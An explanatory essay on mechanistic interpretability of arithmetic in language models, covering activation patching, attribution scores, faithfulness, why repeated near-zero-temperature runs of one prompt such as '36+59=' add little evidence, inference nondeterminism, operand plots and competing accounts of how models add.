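# Single-prompt activation studies at low temperature, and how many prompts a circuit claim needs

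## What is a circuit claim, and what does a study of one prompt measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A circuit is a small set of these parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. A circuit claim states that a particular circuit explains that behaviour over some range of inputs. For arithmetic, the range can be anything from one sum to everything a model does with numbers. Some studies examine a language model while it answers a single sum, with almost no randomness in its output, and then describe "the circuit" for arithmetic. Such a study measures something much narrower than that phrase suggests.

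### One sum inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in many models, short numbers. A model that has tokens for short numbers splits the prompt "36+59=" into four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that each part of the model reads from and adds its output to.

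Attention heads and MLP blocks do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the "=" can fetch information about the 36 and the 59. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model gets the sum right, 95 has the highest logit at the "=". Before drawing a token, the software divides the logits by a number called the temperature. When the temperature is close to zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token.

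An activation is any number or vector that a model computes while processing its input, and a component is a part of the model that researchers treat as a unit, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Because all outputs add up in the residual stream, any component can influence any later one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections between the heads and blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. The number of components also depends heavily on the choice of unit. The five models that Li and Subramani compared have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A circuit made up of the top tenth of the units would therefore have between 23 and 119 members if the units are heads and blocks, and more than 22,000 if they are neurons.

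### Measuring what a component does

The simplest kind of study records activations and looks for a pattern. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used "features" rather than raw neurons. Features are the units of a second network, trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks with few units active at a time. The active features formed several paths. Some carried the rough size of the sum at different levels of precision, another carried its final digit, and together they favoured 95.

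A recording of this kind shows which units were active together, but not whether the answer depended on them. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues also reversed some of the features. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9+9 does. When they reversed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. They warn against reading much into such patterns.

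The most common intervention is activation patching, which takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. It needs a counterfactual prompt, an altered input that supplies the replacement. For "36+59=" a suitable one is "36+58=", whose answer is 94. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on "36+59=" and note how far the logit of 95 exceeds the logit of 94. Suppose the lead is 4.
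2. Run it on "36+58=" and store all the activations.
3. Run it on "36+59=" again, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored value from "36+58=". If the lead of 95 falls from 4 to 2.5, the effect of that component is 1.5.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The result depends heavily on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Components that handle the 36 or the plus sign may have the same activations in both runs. If so, they score zero, even though the model could not do the sum without them. A slightly different counterfactual, "36+51=", would change the final digit and also remove the carry, so the scores would mix the effects of both changes. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for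 non-experts, describes research practice as a sweep over layers, positions and many pairs of prompts, which gives some protection against an unrepresentative pair.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Inserting an activation from "36+58=" into the run on "36+59=" tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep the answer. The reverse patch tests whether it was sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Replacing one component may change nothing if another can do the same job, and restoring a single component may not bring back the answer if the answer needs more than one.

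Combining the results of separate patches assumes that a component's effect stays the same when other components change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this assumption. It also reports a direct test on one connection between two heads in a well-known GPT-2 small circuit for completing sentences with a name. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. The assumption did little harm there, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it covers a single connection in a small model.

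Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average over many prompts, or to a value from another input. The model may never produce a zero there in normal use, so it can fail to give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the sum. Averages are usually safer, but *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where they also fail. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where there are no real activations. Using an average also means that a study of one prompt relies on other prompts for its baseline.

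Patching every connection separately takes at least one run each, which is slow. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, computes the attribution score of a connection as

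score = (z′ − z) · g

where z is the activation on "36+59=", z′ is the activation on "36+58=" and g is the gradient on "36+59=". This is a straight-line approximation, and it can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, the circuits they built from the estimates matched published ones better, averaged over three tasks, than those from earlier automated methods.

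One cause of error is that the output may barely change near z. The gradient is then close to zero, even if a full replacement by z′ would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), deals with this by averaging the gradient at several points on the straight line between the two inputs. They found that five points were enough.

### From scores to a circuit

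Everything described so far yields scores for one prompt and its counterfactual. To find a circuit for a task, researchers collect many such pairs. Four tasks recur in this literature.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Typical counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Anna and Paul went out, Paul gave a drink to | Anna | The second "Paul" becomes a third name |
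| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | Any number above 41 | The first year ends in 01 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | The key on the cabinet |
| Addition | 36+59= | 95 | Another sum, such as 36+58= |

Addition is the easiest of these to sample thoroughly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions, generated from all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers with six wordings for each pair.

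The usual next step is to average each connection's score over all the prompts and keep the highest-ranked connections. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the common rule is to keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target level of performance, generally 80 per cent or more. They also point out that averaging relies on the untested assumption that every prompt is an instance of the same computation. Li and Subramani instead extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then kept the components that appeared in at least a given share of those circuits, half in their main results.

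Suppose connection A scores 0.9 on "36+59=" and zero on two other sums, while connection B scores 0.3 on all three. Both average 0.3, so a ranking by averages would place them equally. A majority rule would keep B and drop A. A study of "36+59=" alone would rank A three times as high as B, and its data could not show that A scores zero on the other two sums.

Once they have a circuit, researchers test it by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

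faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

Each term is the value of the chosen output measure, here the lead of 95 over 94. Suppose the lead is 4 in the full model and −4 when every activation comes from "36+58=", meaning that 94 then leads by 4. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 2.4, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.8. A circuit that left the two answers level would still score 0.5. Scores can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and they depend on the ablation method. It is good practice to compute faithfulness on held-out problems, meaning sums that weren't used to find the circuit, but a study with one prompt has none.

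Researchers often compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have ten connections each and share six, they contain 14 different connections between them, so their Jaccard index is 6/14, or about 0.43. Each circuit shares 60 per cent of its connections with the other, so a published Jaccard index can look low even when two circuits have most of their connections in common.

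The bootstrap shows how far a result depends on the particular prompts in a dataset. Given a dataset of 1,000 sums, a researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then repeats the whole search for a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this 100 times per dataset and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index. They measured variation in the circuits' performance with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. The bootstrap can't show how results would change with kinds of sum that the dataset lacks. It is useless for a dataset of one prompt, because every redraw returns the same prompt.

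### Four strengths of claim

Circuit claims about arithmetic vary in strength with the range of inputs they cover. A prompt claim covers one exact input, such as the claim that replacing a particular head's output on "36+59=" with its output on "36+58=" reduces the lead of the answer "95" by 1.5. A template claim covers every prompt that fits one wording, such as the 10,000 prompts of the form "a+b=" where both are whole numbers from 0 to 99. A task claim covers addition however the user poses it, including "What is the sum of 36 and 59?" and sums with longer numbers.

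The strongest claim is that the circuit is how the model does arithmetic, including subtraction, multiplication and sums in word problems. This is also a claim about the mechanism, meaning the computation the circuit performs rather than the list of its parts. It therefore has to be better supported than rival accounts of that computation, such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, in which the model represents numbers on a helix.

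A study of one prompt tests only the prompt claim. It can do this very well because, as Méloux and colleagues note, researchers can compute a component's effect exactly for a fixed input and a fixed counterfactual. But that effect is not a property of the component alone. Across many sums, it varies with the prompt and the counterfactual, and a claim about a circuit for the template or the task depends on its average. One prompt gives one sample of the effect and no information about how much it varies. Heimersheim and Nanda state the general rule that patching results do not extend to behaviour outside the prompts that produced them.

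Ameisen and colleagues presented their graph for "calc: 36+59=" as a description of a single prompt, and contrasted such graphs with circuits for entire tasks. They also took all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and studied the connections between features that were active on at least ten of those prompts. This broader study is evidence for a template claim, but it covers only one wording.

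Other authors are often less exact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Phrases such as "the circuit" were a common cause, as was extending findings from one set of prompts to others. The figure comes from a pilot study and depends on how the annotators read verbs like "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false results. Wording still matters in a study of one sum, because it determines whether the claim covers one input or every calculation the model can do.

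## What does sampling at near-zero temperature add to the evidence?

A researcher who runs "36+59=" twenty times at a temperature close to zero will almost certainly get the same answer twenty times. This looks like strong evidence, but it follows almost entirely from the way the software picks a token. The software turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gives in this form:

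P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The odds between two tokens depend only on T and the gap between their logits, because the sum cancels out. If the logit of 95 is 2 higher than the logit of 94, the odds of sampling 95 rather than 94 are exp(2/T) to 1.

| Temperature | Lead after dividing by T | Odds of 95 over 94 |
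|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | about 55 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | about 485 million to 1 |

If no other token has a significant probability, the model will answer 94 about once in eight runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, it would probably not answer 94 even once in a million runs. A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so the software skips sampling and takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

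### Temperature acts after the activations

The model computes every activation on "36+59=", including the final logits, before the software divides by T, so those activations are the same at every temperature. Patching effects and attribution scores for the first answer token are also the same, as long as the researcher measures them on the logits. In the earlier example, overwriting one component cut 95's logit lead from 4 to 2.5, an effect of 1.5 whether T is 1 or 0.1.

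Probabilities taken after temperature scaling are less useful for measuring a component's effect when the temperature is low. With only two possible answers, a logit lead of 4 gives the answer 95 a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1, and a lead of 2.5 gives it 0.92. At temperature 0.1 both probabilities round to 1, so a component responsible for that difference in lead would seem to have no effect.

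There is little reason to sample when the answer is one token. A single pass through the model gives the probability of every token at any temperature, whereas twenty samples give only a rough estimate of those probabilities.

### Twenty runs of one sum

At near-zero temperature, a model whose top-scoring token is wrong will repeat the same mistake in nearly every run, so runs can agree on a wrong answer. Grover gave three open models 240 short arithmetic problems, such as (45−12)×3+7. The models solved between 5.8 and 30.4 per cent of them with greedy decoding, and four runs at temperature 0.1 gave almost the same accuracy.

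Agreement between repeated runs also doesn't show that a result is typical of other sums. Suppose a researcher measures a component's effect on "36+59=" twenty times and gets 1.5 each time. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, is then zero, and the confidence interval has no width. This fairly describes how precisely the researcher knows the effect on that prompt, but the first run had already shown that effect. For a claim about addition, the twenty runs still have an effective sample size of one.

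Ecologists call this kind of mistake pseudoreplication, a term Hurlbert (1984) introduced in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In his example, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates one metre and ten metres down in a lake. She puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test may then show that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The experimental units are the locations, and the bags only measure what happens there. In a study of one sum, the prompt corresponds to the location and the runs to the bags.

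Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of them, or 48 per cent of those that used inferential statistics. He blamed the pairing of a design with an unsuitable test, not the design alone. Eight bags are a sensible way to measure one spot, and running one prompt twenty times is fine as long as no one counts the runs as twenty pieces of evidence about addition. In a later reply to a critic, he added that researchers can validly test some experiments that lack replicated treatments.

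Psychologists who study language met a similar problem earlier. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people do equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter happens to choose a list with easy nouns, tests many participants and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another chooses a different list and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Recruiting more participants would only strengthen both results, since each is true of its own list. Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats the chosen words as fixed while the conclusion covers all nouns and verbs. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, two common tests produced false positives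 at ten or more times the intended rate.

Brain imaging is a closer parallel to activation studies, because it also records internal responses to a small set of inputs. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 experiments and judged that 63 needed an analysis that allowed for variation between stimuli. They knew of no original study in the field that had used such an analysis. When they reanalysed existing data, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most datasets.

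Their simulations also show that collecting more data on the same few stimuli makes overconfidence worse, and a study of one prompt is the extreme case. With moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected model reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17 per cent when there were 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67 per cent when there were 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at counting how often a word appeared in a random list depended heavily on which words were used. They tested 500 lists per condition. For lists of 20 items, GPT-4 was right 48.2 per cent of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", but 29.6 per cent when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about four percentage points, which covers the random choice of lists but not the choice of words. GPT-4 is an old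 model, so the size of the gap matters more than the accuracy figures themselves.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists pseudoreplication among the typical failures in research on language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a study that treats 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a real case in which 8,830 responses to 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

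Some studies of model internals already avoid the error of treating rows from the same prompt as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computes its statistics within each prompt first and then across prompts. For one measurement, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The paper reports one exception, a set of tests that counts 195 rows from only 75 prompts.

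### When the model writes out its working

Temperature can affect activations once the model has produced its first token, because the software adds each chosen token to the input that the model uses to compute all later activations. This matters most for a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer, but also for models that write a number one digit at a time.

A model asked to show its working for 36+59 might add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and combine the results, or it might add 36 and 60 and subtract 1. Suppose it uses the second method in 40 per cent of runs at temperature 1. A researcher sampling near temperature zero would probably see only the first method, and would record activations for the final 95 that depend on that particular text. The low-temperature chain need not even be the most probable one, since greedy decoding picks the most probable token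 at each step without comparing complete chains.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a calculation nine models do while writing out their working, using problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a value from a model's activations, on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on the problem statement recovered B in 50.5 per cent of the test problems and A in 17.9 per cent. Once the model had started its working, probes recovered B every time and A almost every time.

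Kudo and colleagues then patched activations while holding the written steps fixed. Replacing activations in the later steps often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. For problems of this kind, recording activations only during the prompt would miss most of the calculation. Simple sums that a model answers in one token may well be different.

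An earlier version of the work, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), includes an experiment on the role of the text itself. The researchers took activations from a problem with a different value of B and inserted them where the original problem stated B. The final answer matched the new value in all 2,000 test problems when the model then wrote its own working, but never changed when the researchers forced it to keep the original working. The inserted activations had influenced the answer through the written steps, so their measured effect depended entirely on whether those steps could change.

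Sampling several chains is therefore useful for claims about how a model usually reaches its answer, or about whether a component matters on every route. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single output can badly misrepresent a prompt when the possible outputs vary widely. A researcher could sample at the temperature people normally use, sort the chains by method, and repeat the patching within each group.

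If twenty chains sampled at temperature 1 all used the same method, that would be evidence against the model using any other method in 14 per cent or more of runs, because such a method would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of never appearing. Twenty identical chains at temperature 0.1 would not support that conclusion about temperature 1. In either case, the evidence would cover only 36+59.

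### Why temperature zero is not perfectly repeatable

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small numerical differences can remain. Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. They round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Many language models use lower-precision formats to save memory and time, and these formats round more coarsely.

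The same prompt can give different results at near-zero temperature, mainly because batch size varies. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up long sums, so a user's result can depend on how busy the server is. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the main cause is not the one commonly given, which is that parallel processors finish their share of the work in an unpredictable order. It reported that one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave results that were identical to the last bit.

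Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the team replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

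The fix slows the model down. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported similar results for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

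Researchers who run a model on their own machine can avoid most run-to-run variation by keeping the hardware, software and batch fixed. The activations on a prompt should then normally be identical each time. However, Thinking Machines Lab notes that when computing gradients, FlashAttention, a popular attention routine, commonly lets processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Attribution scores based on gradients can therefore differ slightly between runs even if the activations do not.

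Differences of this size rarely change a one-token answer when one token has a clear lead. They matter when two tokens are almost tied, which is more likely to happen somewhere in a long chain of thought. This variation doesn't make repeated runs more useful as evidence about other inputs. The 80 texts about Feynman reflect how rounding errors affected the answers to one question, and another question could have a completely different pattern of near-ties.

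### Repeating, reproducing and generalising

Sampling at low temperature makes results easier to interpret and check. If the odds of 95 over 94 are 7 to 1 at temperature 1, a switch from 95 to 94 after a patch could easily be chance. At temperature 0.1, the researcher can almost rule out chance. A fixed output also makes errors easier to find, because different outputs from two runs point to a difference in the software, hardware or settings. Another laboratory can check the measurement without collecting hundreds of samples.

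These advantages concern only one of three things that people mean when they call a result reproducible.

| Sense | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run | Prompt, model, settings and software | Only sampling and rounding |
| Reproducing an analysis | Question and data | Analyst, code and choices of method |
| Generalising to new inputs | Model and claim | Prompts |

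Lin draws a related distinction between consistency over repeated tests, consistency across equivalent wordings, and generalisation to other prompts and models. Sampling at near-zero temperature greatly improves consistency over repeated tests but does not help with the other two.

An analysis can fail to reproduce even when the model's outputs stay the same. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then examined its own ranking. Four further results depended on undocumented choices, including how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable. A circuit study involves similar choices, such as the counterfactual prompt, the type of ablation and the cut-off for including a connection. Even the temperature can be hard to recover from a paper. Ball and colleagues, for example, give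 it as 0.7 in one sentence and 0.9 in another.

Generalising requires testing different inputs, and two versions of a study by Kudo and colleagues show how much the choice of inputs can matter. In the earlier version, a probe recovered B from the problem statement in 99.7 per cent of test problems for Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers concluded that models solve one-step sums before they start writing. In the later version, the figure for the same model and type of problem was 50.5 per cent, and they concluded that models solve the sums while writing. They had kept every sum in the probe's training set out of the later version's test set, so that the probe could not rely on memorised answers. That change may account for much of the drop. Rerunning the original test at temperature zero would still have produced a figure close to 99.7 per cent.

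## What can one arithmetic prompt tell apart?

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "36+59=" and finds a neuron that is strongly active at the "=". The neuron might respond to the number 36, to the total 95, or to a property this sum shares with thousands of others. The table below lists seven possible rules and the number of sums that fit each one when both numbers range from 0 to 99. The last three columns show whether the neuron would be active on three other sums under each rule.

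| The neuron is active when | Sums that fit, out of 10,000 | 12+33=45 | 41+49=90 | 36+22=58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number is 36 | 100 | No | No | Yes |
| The total is exactly 95 | 96 | No | No | No |
| The total is from 90 to 99 | 955 | No | Yes | No |
| The total ends in 5 | 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| The total is divisible by 5 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The first number is even | 5,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
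| The prompt is any sum at all | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven rules fit 36+59, so that prompt can't distinguish them. No two rows have the same pattern of answers on the three extra sums, so those sums together distinguish all seven rules. Two extra sums would be too few, since two yes-or-no results can combine in only four ways.

A neuron that is active on one sum probably follows a broad rule, although narrow rules make the most tempting labels. If a model had equal numbers of neurons following each rule, on average more than half of the neurons active on a randomly chosen sum would respond to every sum, and only about one in 200 would be specific to a total of 95. Real models won't have equal numbers, but broad units do seem to be common. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the features active on addition prompts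 in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to represent only that the text involves numbers or mathematics, and that many others raise the probability of outputting a number, whatever its value.

A neuron that is silent on all three extra sums fits the rule for a total of 95, but it also fits other rules missing from the table. It might respond to 59 as the second number, or to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The researcher therefore also needs sums on which the favoured rule predicts activity. For example, a neuron for the total 95 should be active on 41+54, while a neuron for 6 plus 9 should be silent on that sum but active on 16+29.

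Ameisen and colleagues made a labelling mistake of this kind. They thought a feature represented totals ending in 5, based on the text that followed its activations in ordinary documents. It responded instead to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both 12+33 and 16+29 equal 45, but only the second sum would have activated it.

The table also treats activity as all or nothing, whereas activations vary in strength. An activation of 3.2 is high only if the neuron is usually lower on other sums, which can't be determined from one prompt.

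Some rules are impossible for a unit that combines the two numbers in a single step, as Ameisen and colleagues show with a short argument. Before applying its nonlinear function, such a unit adds a contribution u from the first number to a contribution v from the second, and it is active if the result is above zero. Two of the sums that make 95 are 36+59 and 41+54. Swapping their second numbers gives 36+54 and 41+59, which use the same four contributions:

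[u(36) + v(59)] + [u(41) + v(54)] = [u(36) + v(54)] + [u(41) + v(59)]

If the unit is active on both sums that make 95, the left side is above zero. At least one bracket on the right must then be above zero, so the unit is also active on a sum that makes 90 or 100. A unit that responds only to 95 therefore needs other units to compute part of the answer first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these include "lookup table" features such as the one for 6 plus 9.

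### Plotting every sum at once

For two-digit addition, a researcher can run all 10,000 sums with little compute instead of choosing extra prompts by hand. The results fit in one square plot, with the first number on one axis, the second on the other, and each cell coloured by the unit's activity. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) drew such plots for neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Anthropic's researchers adopted them for features and called them operand plots (an operand is one of the numbers in a sum).

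The prompt "36+59=" is a single cell of an operand plot. A unit for the first number 36 would appear as one line parallel to an axis, and a unit for the total 95 as one diagonal line. A unit for totals ending in 5 would appear as diagonals ten cells apart, and a unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a lattice of dots. These shapes are easy to tell apart by eye, but a single active cell is compatible with all of them.

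Ameisen and colleagues started from the graph for "calc: 36+59=" and drew an operand plot, covering the whole grid of operand pairs, for each feature active at the "=". The plots showed lookup features at two levels of precision. One handled the final digits 6 and 9, and another responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which supported a feature for totals near 92. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers ran causal tests of this graph only on the original sum. Reversing the 6-plus-9 features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and reversing the feature for totals ending in 95 spread them more widely.

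*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the exercise in another model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It ran 10,000 additions through the model and looked at neurons instead of features. It reports neurons for the total's last digit, its tens digit, and remainders, such as whether the total is odd or even.

An operand plot fully describes a unit's behavior on these sums in this wording, but the unit may have other uses. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-plus-9 feature active in the middle of an academic citation, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6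 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether neurons behave the same way on sums written in symbols, words and code.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call "existence proofs" and describe as a biased sample. Even these cases show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A reader who sees one clear graph therefore can't assume that a graph for another prompt would be equally clear or show the same kind of mechanism.

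The graphs are also limited because they describe a replacement network that imitates the original model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. They had used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence. For a graph of a single prompt, they add back the difference between the two networks as "error nodes", which make the outputs match but have no interpretation. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph for 36+59 can show information moving from the 36 to the "=" but not why a head attended to the 36.

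### Four accounts of addition

The simplest explanation for a correct answer is that the model memorised "36+59=95" from its training data. Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether language models memorise arithmetic or use a general algorithm, and concluded that the models do neither. They studied four models, using 100 prompts per operation to find a circuit and another 100 to test it. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the circuits for the four basic operations had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

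About 200 neurons per layer in the later MLP blocks were enough for good performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple rule, such as the first number being even or the total being in a certain range. Many of the neurons slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their rule, and others pass information to later layers. The correct answer gets the highest logit because it fits more of the active rules, or fits them more strongly, than other answers do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

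The evidence for the rules is causal, but less clear-cut than the 91 per cent suggests. The researchers compiled the list of rules by looking at activation patterns, and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and those fitting the rule exceeded 0.6. Removing all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and usually did less harm to other prompts. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of matching neurons doesn't explain the errors, though those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

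Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. They searched for the groups using 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, scoring each neuron by how well its activity distinguished one pair of digits from another. They then took 200 pairs of sums and swapped each group's activations between the two sums in a pair. For example, they took 347+231=578 and gave its units group the activations from 261+512=773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

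In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced exactly the intended change in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, they did so in 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. The intended answer gained more probability than any other mixture of old and new digits, which supports the idea of separate groups. But for units and tens swaps in Llama 3 8B, it gained less than half the probability that the original answer lost. On average, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the groups.

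Baeumel and colleagues found the groups using only sums without a carry, but 36+59 has one. They tested carries separately by inserting the units group from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into a run on 347+231. The probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose much more than the probability of 582, which includes the carry. They concluded that other parts of the model probably handle carries. On 36+59, their groups would therefore account for the 5 and for 3+5=8 in the tens place, but not for the carry that turns the 8 into a 9.

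A third group of studies starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran all 10,000 two-digit sums through three models, which answered between 77.2 and 98 per cent of them correctly. They found that each number has a position on several circles, along with a position on a line that reflects its size, and the combination forms their helix. A circle with a period of 10 brings a number back to the same place every ten steps, so 36 and 46 share a position on it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by an interpretability company, describes addition as a set of small sums on these circles, done in parallel. For 36+59 they are:

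| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely. But 94, 95 and 96 are very close together on it, and Goodfire suggests that the small circles help separate such neighbours. On the circle with a period of 2, for instance, 95 is opposite both 94 and 96.

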